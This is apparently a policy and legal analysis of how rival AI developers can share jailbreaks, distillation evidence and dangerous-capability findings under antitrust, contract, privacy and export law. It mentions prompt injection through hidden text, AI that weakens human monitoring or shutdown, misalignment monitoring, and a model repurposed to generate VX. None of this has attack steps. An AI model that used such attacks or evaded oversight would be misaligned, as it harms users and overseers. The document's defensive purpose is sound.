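Closed membership can also create problems under competition law. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against by-laws that let member newspapers keep their competitors out of the news agency. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is probably much less important to a developer than a wire service was to a newspaper in 1945. But as the exchange becomes more useful, the Forum has more reason to admit members by objective criteria.

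**Refusing the same customers.** Two developers that exchange lists of suspicious accounts can rely on *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), in which the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn each other about contractors who were abusing their contracts to get more cement than their jobs required. The makers shared facts to protect themselves from fraud and hadn't agreed on how to treat the contractors. Warnings about fake accounts and stolen payment cards look similar.

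The position changes if both developers promise to block any account that either one flags. This is a group boycott, an agreement by competitors not to deal with somebody. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. They argued they needed the boycott to stop piracy. The Supreme Court ruled against them and added that the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying was illegal. A court could rule the same way against developers who jointly refused to serve companies that distil their models.

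The court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), reserving outright condemnation mainly for boycotts by firms that have market power or control something competitors need. Frontier developers might well fit that description, particularly when they refuse a customer that also builds competing models.

A joint promise is also harder on innocent customers. In the earlier example with two detectors, about 100 of the 164 accounts that both developers flagged were honest. An honest customer loses access to both developers under a joint promise, but if each developer reviews the evidence and decides separately, a customer banned by one may still be able to use the other's services. Developers can still treat a partner's flag as evidence, as long as each remains free to reach its own decision and records its reasons.

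Frontier Model Forum members have been more cautious than this. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the Forum's director, who told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Bloomberg Law reported in April that members do exchange some information about distillation, so the law seems to have limited their cooperation without stopping it.

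**Delaying a release.** An agreement to hold back new models limits output, and Felstead thinks a court could condemn it outright. He considers a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then stop work on similar models.

The legal risk depends on how the developers commit to a pause. If each decides on its own to pause, perhaps under public pressure, they have made no agreement and run little risk. They could instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. A formal agreement among the developers carries the most legal risk. He also points out that verification and penalties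 for leaving make a pause more likely to hold, but help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and courts can't make an exception for an industry that considers competition too dangerous. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product, but a developer would have to go through years of litigation to find out.

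Shorter delays raise the same issue. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical in which several companies would each like to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model, but fear falling behind rivals if they do so alone. They might also want to restrict their new models to trusted customers at first, because a distiller could get round one company's restriction by using another company's model of comparable strength. Both plans require rivals to agree on when customers get a product. An order from Congress requiring the delay would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring.

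### Protection under existing law

Cybersecurity firms once had similar worries. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, jointly stated that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that cyber threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. They reaffirmed a Justice Department letter from 2000 that raised no objection to an exchange of security information among energy companies.

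The statement would be a good guide for exchanging jailbreaks, which are equally technical. However, it does not specifically address AI models, and it describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so private plaintiffs and state authorities can still sue.

Congress went further with the 2015 sharing act. Under that law, private entities don't violate federal or state antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other deal with a threat. "Private entity" covers companies, non-profits and individuals, but not foreign governments.

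A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify certain features of a cybersecurity threat, such as a vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The act defines threats and controls in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its data. Details of a stolen access key clearly qualify as an indicator. Hidden text that makes an AI agent reveal a customer's files probably qualifies too, because it compromises the confidentiality of data.

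A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is harder to fit in. The user may have a legitimate account, the system keeps working, and nobody steals any data. The harm would be to people who have no connection with the system. A developer could argue that the model's safeguards are security controls, but they exist to stop dangerous answers rather than to protect the computer. News that an unreleased model is good at designing pathogens fits even less well, since nobody has attacked anything.

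Whether the act covers distillation depends on how it is done. The act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so it may not cover an honest subscriber who collects a model's answers for training. Using fake identities or stolen keys goes beyond a breach of terms, so that exclusion doesn't apply. Just Security concludes that the act doesn't cover current AI risks. That is right for dangerous capabilities, but the act does cover many of the break-ins and frauds that developers also face.

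The act doesn't permit boycotts or protect exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. It therefore wouldn't protect a joint refusal to serve distillers or an exchange of release dates. Organisations would need to be careful even when sharing a list of suspicious accounts, because a plaintiff might call it a customer list.

The law is also temporary. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, when a government shutdown began, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The latest extension runs out on December 11, 2026. Anything companies shared while the law was in force stays protected, so partners should record the date of each exchange and decide in advance what they will stop sharing if the law lapses again.

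The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, they also face only single damages, which would reduce the $360 million in the earlier example to $120 million. The agencies then publish the partners' names and the venture's aims.

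This statute would have suited the study on poisoned training data well if the developers involved had been competitors. They could have agreed in writing to train models together, test them and exchange the results. They couldn't have added a clause delaying their next releases, because the statute doesn't cover agreements that restrict how partners market their own products. The statute is also a poor fit for urgent threat sharing. As Just Security notes, engineers who need to warn a rival the same day won't have a formal contract to notify.

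Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department replies with a business review letter, and the FTC offers a similar advisory opinion. Both often take months, which is too slow for a question about a particular attack, so they work best for stable arrangements such as a hub's rules on membership and permitted uses. A hub that obtained a letter for its standing procedure could use that procedure to handle later attacks. The letter would not be a defence in a private lawsuit.

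In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which dated from 2000. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidance and invited comments until April 24. Their questions covered data sharing and new kinds of alliance, among other topics. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". RAND and several other think tanks used the inquiry to request guidance on AI security. No new guidelines appear to have followed, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

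### The bill before Congress

On July 23, 2026, two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105, with H.R. 9914 as its House counterpart) applies to six risks:

- a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security;
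- AI substantially helps somebody to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health;
- AI substantially weakens the ability of those responsible to monitor, control or shut it down;
- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes;
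- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes or serves a covered nation.

The bill would protect organisations that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, or that agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce one. The exclusive purpose must be security, meaning that other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action. Anyone who receives information must use it for security and keep reasonable internal controls on other uses.

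The bill would cover several findings that fit poorly under the 2015 act:

| What a developer wants to share | 2015 sharing act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| An address used to break into its servers | Covered | Covered only if the break-in relates to one of the six risks |
| A jailbreak that yields advice on making a biological weapon | Doubtful | Probably covered |
| Accounts that a Chinese company uses for distillation | Probably covered if they involve fraud | Covered if the threat to national security is significant |
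| Distillation by a US start-up that keeps every safeguard | Doubtful unless it involves fraud | Probably not covered |
| An unreleased model's skill at designing pathogens | Probably not covered | Probably covered |

The bill thus largely distinguishes between dangers to the public and developers' lost sales, as a good joint threat model should. It has no expiry date.

The bill's protection is an affirmative defence, so companies that are sued have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for security. Because purpose is a question of fact, they may have to hand over internal documents and question witnesses before a court accepts the defence. The bill could therefore make a company more likely to win a lawsuit without sparing it the expense. Good records from the time of the exchange would be essential as evidence.

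Before starting an agreed delay, the companies must also send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The notice must identify the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period and sets no maximum length for the delay. The department must keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

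The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement that violates antitrust law. Even companies that had proved their good faith could still face an injunction if the government showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. An agreed delay could do this, for example, by holding up defensive tools that hospitals needed.

The bill's limits are looser than its sponsors' descriptions suggest. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff lists boycotts, price-fixing and market allocation among the things that would remain illegal, but in the bill that list restricts only the protection for exchanging information, not the protection for agreed delays and limits. Developers who notified the department first might therefore argue that jointly refusing to serve certain customers is a protected way of "limiting" the use of AI. A court might reject the argument,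 but Congress could prevent it by applying the list to both kinds of conduct.

The list also omits customer lists and plans for future competition, which the 2015 act's list includes. The omission makes sense for security, since partners may need to identify hostile accounts or discuss a dangerous model before its release. But it also removes two of the older law's protections for competition, which makes the requirement of an exclusive purpose more important.

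Supporters also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The article pictures both Senate sponsors, so the text presumably resembled theirs. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the exemption remains. Developers can't rely on it until it becomes law.

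### How much protection developers need

Supporters of the bill argue that uncertainty about the law does harm even when sharing is legal. An article in Just Security describes researchers who could warn a rival quickly but give up because legal review takes too long. Small companies have fewer lawyers and may find the review harder. The article's evidence comes largely from off-the-record remarks by developers' staff and from the companies' own statements. Its authors' institute also advised the bill's sponsors. The Forum director's testimony is better evidence because he described a particular conversation that members had avoided, but he represents companies that would benefit from the exemption.

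Support for the bill extends well beyond the developers. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) includes endorsements from Health-ISAC, the Heritage Foundation, several AI safety groups and only one frontier developer, Google. Encode AI, one of the safety groups, argues that clear protection would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent". This fits the incentives of rivals, since a company that prefers to withhold its findings can blame antitrust law and look responsible. Just Security also concedes that competition and personal rivalries limit cooperation. Legal protection would therefore probably increase sharing, but by less than the companies' complaints suggest.

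Others think developers can already do most of what they need. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI required special treatment. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within current law, and another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

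The experts also disagreed about what a court could consider. One objected to any approach that weighs lost competition against greater safety, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and competition agencies have no expertise in the subject. That objection matters much less for sharing a jailbreak, which leaves competition intact, than for an agreed delay, where safety is the only justification. The answers are weak evidence of what the experts think about threat sharing, because the Chamber asked about slower rollouts and published only selected, anonymous answers.

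AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Several officials suspect that the companies want to protect their position. On September 15, FTC chair Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that companies were requesting both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Because regulation could raise costs for new competitors while the exemption let established companies cooperate, he concluded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

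These critics were mostly responding to the proposed slowdown. The administration itself promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, and Ferguson had supported new guidance on collaboration in February. The critics' case is strongest against the bill's protection for agreed delays, which would let the leading companies decide together, and largely in secret, when customers get new products. It is weaker against an exchange of attack samples, although a hub that excluded small developers could give its members an advantage.

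Congress could pass the protection for sharing and leave agreed delays for a separate debate. The agencies could act sooner by extending their 2014 statement to jailbreaks, distillation and dangerous capabilities. This would reassure many in-house lawyers with little harm to competition. It wouldn't stop private lawsuits, though, and Congress took another 20 months to pass the 2015 act after the agencies issued their statement.

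### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On September 18, 2026, before any new guidance had appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

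The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 calling for the industry to slow down together. Leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI later replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

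Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains how the plaintiffs use this sequence. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As confirmation, they cite OpenAI's disclosure that it had worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In their view, Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply shows that they went ahead anyway. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

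The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask Congress for an exemption. Their hardest task is to prove an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. Four executives who praise the same idea may each be expressing their own opinion. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even if those rules would reduce competition. The plaintiffs' best fact is probably the weeks of private work, but it supports their claim much less if the companies discussed tests and attacks than if they discussed release dates.

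To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown took place and cost them money. No ruling appears to have been publicly reported yet, so the lawsuit doesn't establish that the companies did anything wrong. It doesn't challenge the exchange of threat information.

Still, a threat exchange could become evidence in a case like this one, because it shows that rivals met regularly and in private. Partners can reduce the risk by not discussing release dates or the pace of development in security meetings. They should have a written agenda and end the discussion if somebody raises those subjects. Companies that want to explore a joint delay should do so separately, with their own antitrust lawyers, and preferably through a request to the government.

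### Competition law in the European Union

A US exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe, where EU competition law applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect the EU market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition by their object or effect. The ban expressly covers agreements to limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment", which closely describes an agreed pause. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

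An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it meets four conditions. It has to improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in the market. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions. A shared defence against jailbreaks probably could, if it restricted competition at all, because customers benefit and each developer keeps competing. A pause would be harder to defend, since the companies would have to show that no milder measure could have reduced the danger.

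The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are strictest about exchanges of commercially sensitive information, such as future prices and product plans. A company can break the law just by receiving such information, because the Commission presumes that a company that stays in the market will take account of what it has learned. A developer that receives a rival's release date by mistake should therefore object clearly and record the objection. The guidelines also suggest safeguards, including independent third parties and clean teams, which are small groups kept separate from commercial staff.

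EU cybersecurity law encourages organisations to share threat information voluntarily, but it has no antitrust exemption like the one in the 2015 US act.

Joint research has a safe harbour, the research and development block exemption of 2023. The exemption covers competitors only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% when they sign the agreement. All partners must have access to the final results, and they can't use the project to fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output. A developer and a university should qualify easily. Two or three of the leading developers might exceed the market-share limit, depending on how the Commission defined the market. Their research could still be legal, but they would have to assess it under the four conditions.

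Rivals can break competition law in the course of legitimate technical work, as a case about car emissions shows. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. In 2021 the Commission found that they had also agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to their work on a standard filler neck, quality standards for the fluid or joint software to control the dose.

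## Confidentiality, ownership, personal data and export rules

The carmakers in the AdBlue case were fined over a collaboration that began as legitimate technical work. A written agreement that defines the subject of a partnership makes such drift less likely. The agreement must also settle who may see the partners' material, who owns the results, and what happens when a court or regulator asks for them. Few such agreements are public, but METR, which assesses frontier models, has disclosed more than most about its terms with developers.

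### What is confidential and what partners may do with it

Partners can treat everything they exchange as confidential, or only what the sender marks. Blanket confidentiality suits engineers who phone each other during an attack, but it also covers common knowledge, so staff may stop taking it seriously. Marking makes it clearer what is confidential, but leaves information unprotected if the sender forgets to mark it. A workable compromise is to protect anything marked, plus a short list of categories that need no marking, such as unfixed vulnerabilities and facts about unreleased models.

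Most agreements exclude from confidentiality any information that is already public or that the recipient developed independently. Rival developers often find the same jailbreak separately, so each should be able to prove what it knew and when. A developer can hash its write-up on the day it finds the jailbreak and give the hash to the hub, much as Anthropic publishes hashes for software flaws.

For permitted use, partners can list the purposes they allow or the ones they forbid. The FMF's covered uses are a list of allowed purposes, which protects the sender better because it rules out anything nobody thought of. A shorter clause could read:

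> The recipient may use shared information only to detect, test for, investigate or repair security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities in its own systems. It may not use the information to improve a product's general abilities, to plan prices or releases, or to advertise against the owner. After this agreement ends, the recipient may keep any defence it has built with the information.

The last sentence is there because a developer can't easily remove a partner's jailbreak from a filter trained on it. Without that sentence, a company that left the partnership might have to switch the filter off.

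Partners should also watch for a "residuals" clause, common in technology contracts, which lets staff use whatever they remember. An engineer could then use a rival's training method in product work as long as nobody had written it down.

### Who may see it

METR tests unreleased models from competing developers, so a careless remark by one of its researchers could reveal one company's plans to another. METR sorts information into six levels, ranging from public information to information restricted to a single project (METR, 2026). Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's answers. They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is.

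METR also trains staff to avoid leaks that a contract probably wouldn't cover. For example, the title of a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. A researcher who confirms that METR doesn't have access to one model also helps a listener work out which models it can access. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses, a practice that partners could adopt with very little effort.

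For the most sensitive findings, partners can set up clean teams, which merging companies use to compare costs and customers while they are still legally competitors. In an AI partnership, each developer might name four people who have no part in pricing, product planning or training new models. If a partner's unreleased model proved good at designing toxins, these people would read the full results. They would send their own companies only an agreed output, such as advice to repeat a certain test with more attempts per question, after a lawyer had checked the wording. They would then stay out of product work for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

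Clean teams are slow, and they work much better for findings about capabilities than for jailbreaks, because the engineers who repair a filter need the attack text itself. They are also hard for small developers to staff, since their best security people may also train the model. Such a company could appoint an outside specialist or ask the hub to read the material on its behalf.

### Storage and deletion

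The owner of confidential material can send copies to the recipient or let the recipient read it on the owner's machines. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company also supplied hardware and office space. Evaluators who work this way don't need to take copies, so there is less to protect or delete later. However, the company can see what they look at and can end their access at any time.

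If recipients keep copies, the agreement should say how long they may keep each kind of material. They might have to delete indicators, which go out of date quickly, after 90 days, but could keep jailbreaks for much longer. The same limits should apply to backups.

A deletion clause should give way to a legal duty to keep evidence, and the recipient should tell the owner when this happens. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

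### Who owns joint results

Each partner normally keeps ownership of what it brought to the project. Ownership of joint results is harder to settle, and calling them "jointly owned" without further terms can leave the partners unsure of their rights. In the United States, either co-owner of a patent may use or license the invention without asking the other or sharing the income, unless they agree otherwise, whereas in Britain a co-owner needs the other's consent to license it. It is usually simpler to give one partner ownership and the others a permanent free licence for security work.

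Copyright may not protect material that an AI system wrote. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author, so test questions that a model wrote by itself may have no copyright owner. The contract then has to protect them, for example by forbidding partners to publish the questions or train models on them.

The agreement should include a separate clause on transcripts from testing a rival's model. Developers' standard terms usually forbid customers from training competing models on their models' answers. Read strictly, such terms could stop a tester from using a rival's answers to build a filter against the same attack, so the clause should expressly allow this use.

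### Review before publication

METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 show how important the publication clause is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. They worked from an internal version of the company's report, and examples left out of the public version persuaded them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

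Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. Readers therefore learned that the public evidence made the monitoring look better than it was, although they couldn't see the examples. If Anthropic had used its veto, they would have had only that evidence. Anthropic deserves credit for its restraint, but partners should write a better clause rather than rely on such restraint.

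METR's later work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had different terms. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions freely, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

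The right to describe redactions made a practical difference. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement is consistent with that number, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks were low.

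Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. That description is fair, and readers have to trust METR's judgement. But full publication was never likely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It also proposes that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, which would give readers another reason to accept a conclusion they can't check.

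A clause based on METR's later terms could read:

> The author sends the owner a draft at least 30 days before publication. Within that time, the owner may ask the author to remove the owner's confidential information, personal data, or details that would help someone exploit an unrepaired weakness. The owner must identify each passage and give a reason. The owner may not require changes to the conclusions. A reviewer named in advance decides any dispute within ten days. If the owner does not reply, the author may publish. The author may state that the owner had material removed, what kind it was, and whether the conclusions depend on it.

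Thirty days is generous to the owner. METR sent out the draft one week before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sent the draft as notice, not for approval. A week is probably enough if the owner has already seen the facts, but not if engineers have to check whether a published attack still works.

### Orders to disclose, breach and exit

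A court or agency may order a recipient to hand over a partner's material. The usual clause requires the recipient to tell the owner first, if the law permits, so that the owner can ask the court to limit the order. The recipient must then disclose only what the order requires. Confidentiality terms can't override legal protections for whistleblowers. US trade-secret law protects individuals who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.

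METR's experience suggests that the breach clause should have a low threshold for notice. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. If the clause covered only a confirmed loss of its material, a developer whose unreleased model METR was testing would have had no right to be told about either incident. A better clause would require notice within a day or two whenever someone tries to enter a system that holds the partner's material.

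Any partner should be able to leave at short notice, but its duty to keep secrets has to continue after it leaves. METR's pilot included a "silent exit option", which would let a company withdraw without public notice. This makes it easier to recruit companies that fear embarrassment. It also lets companies with the worst results withdraw unnoticed, so the published findings may make the industry look better than it is. The organiser could reduce this problem by publishing how many companies left, but not their names.

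### How trade-secret law treats shared material

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and an EU directive of the same year define trade secrets in much the same way. The information must not be generally known, must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. An owner can share a trade secret without losing protection if the recipient has a duty to keep it confidential. But an owner who discloses it to people with no such duty loses the rights to it, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

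A vague agreement is dangerous for the owner of shared information. If partners promise only to treat each other's information "appropriately", a recipient accused of misusing a detection method can argue that it never knew the method was secret, and that the owner hadn't taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets because it hadn't defined them.

An owner can also lose protection by ignoring an agreement's precise terms. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the agreement required the owner to confirm in writing within 20 days that anything it had disclosed orally was confidential. Convolve, which had developed hard drive technology, argued that everyone understood the talks to be confidential. The appeals court enforced the written rule, and Convolve lost its claim to the secrets it hadn't confirmed. Engineers who share attack details by phone would often break such a rule, so partners in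 a threat exchange should leave it out of their agreement.

If the duty of confidentiality expires after a fixed term, such as three years, the owner may find it hard to claim afterwards that the information is still a trade secret. The duty should last as long as the information remains secret for trade secrets, with a shorter period for ordinary material.

Even a good agreement won't make all shared material a trade secret. For example, an attacker who wrote a jailbreak may already have posted it online. The score at which a developer's filter blocks a request is a much stronger candidate. But trade-secret law lets others discover a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, so a rival that works out the score through ordinary testing hasn't stolen it, although it may have broken the developer's terms of service.

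### Personal data in account records

A list of suspicious accounts may contain names, email addresses, payment details and conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such records when a developer serves people in the EU, and requires a lawful basis for sharing them. Because attackers won't consent, developers would normally rely on "legitimate interests" instead. To do so, a developer must have a real purpose, need to share the data to achieve it, and check that the users' interests don't outweigh it.

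The GDPR's preamble recognises preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests, as long as the processing is strictly necessary. A developer would find it difficult to justify sending a rival every flagged account when private set intersection could identify the accounts both had flagged. The developer should also mention this sharing in its privacy notice and arrange a lawful way to send data outside the EU. A list that labels people as suspected criminals may fall under stricter rules on data about offences.

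In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what certain online services may disclose voluntarily. It treats rivals and government agencies differently:

| | To a rival developer | To a government agency |
|---|---|---|
| Content of users' communications | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Other account records, such as names and network addresses | Allowed | Forbidden unless an exception applies |

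A developer covered by the act could therefore send a list of accounts to a competitor more easily than to CISA. The exceptions include the user's consent, certain emergencies and the protection of the provider's own rights or property. A developer could argue that it is protecting its own property when it shows a distiller's prompts to a rival, but the argument is weaker when only the rival benefits.

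How far the act covers chatbots is unsettled, because Congress wrote it for services that carry or store messages between people, and a prompt is addressed to the company's own system. Developers can avoid much of the uncertainty by sharing the attack text without the rest of the conversation. For cyber threat indicators, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 overrides such limits on disclosure while it remains in force, but the sender must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

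Hashing a customer list doesn't take it outside these rules, because EU law treats information as personal if somebody can link it to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Partners exchange hashed identifiers so that each can recognise the customers they share. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. That could help a hub that stores hashes without the key or any customer records, but it would rarely help two developers comparing customers.

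### Export rules and foreign staff

US export rules apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, controlled technical information is exported when someone sends it abroad or shows it to a foreign citizen inside the United States (a "deemed export"). If a developer in San Francisco gives controlled information to a partner's engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China. The deemed export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or recognised refugees. Organisations may therefore need to check each member of a clean team individually. Banning all foreign staff instead can break US law against discrimination in hiring.

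Most threat information probably isn't subject to export controls. Nobody could learn how to build a controlled item from a list of fraudulent accounts or a typical jailbreak. Methods for producing certain pathogens and toxins are controlled, and so is some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. The software rules exempt information sent to those responsible for fixing a flaw or handling an incident. A developer that reports a flaw to the software's maintainer fits this exemption well, but it's less clear that the exemption covers a developer that sends a working attack to five rivals to study.

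In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the whole rule that included them. A hub also has to consider where its members work. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so a message to its researchers may be an export even though Google is an American company.

Meserole asked for guidance on export law and singled out distillation as especially unclear. The request is reasonable because rules written around lists of equipment and pathogens offer little guidance on a transcript in which a model explains how to use them. An agency could clarify much of this with a dozen worked examples. Until it does, a hub can ask senders to state whether a finding contains weapons-related or intrusion technology, and hold back anything uncertain until a specialist has reviewed it.

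Export law exempts universities' fundamental research, meaning research whose results they are free to publish. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information without endangering the exemption, but a general veto over publication could end it. The university might then need export licences for its foreign students. The limits in the sample publication clause therefore protect researchers under export law too, though a university should check the exact wording with its export office.

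### Biological and chemical findings too dangerous to publish

An embargo on a software flaw can end once a patch makes publication reasonably safe. No patch exists for a method of making a nerve agent, so partners can't apply the same deadline. They need to decide how to handle such a finding before testing starts, when nobody yet has a result they want to publish.

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US drug-discovery company, had to decide how much to publish after they changed a model designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it would favour them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. In 2022 they published the general method and a warning, but withheld the new molecules. This avoided giving readers a list of poisons, but it also prevented them from checking how many of the candidates would have worked.

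Microsoft and its partners later found a way to let selected researchers check their work. They used AI to redesign toxic proteins and showed that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. As in coordinated disclosure, they told the suppliers and helped improve the software, then published in October 2025. IBBIS, a separate biosecurity organisation, holds the data that remains dangerous and decides which researchers may see it.

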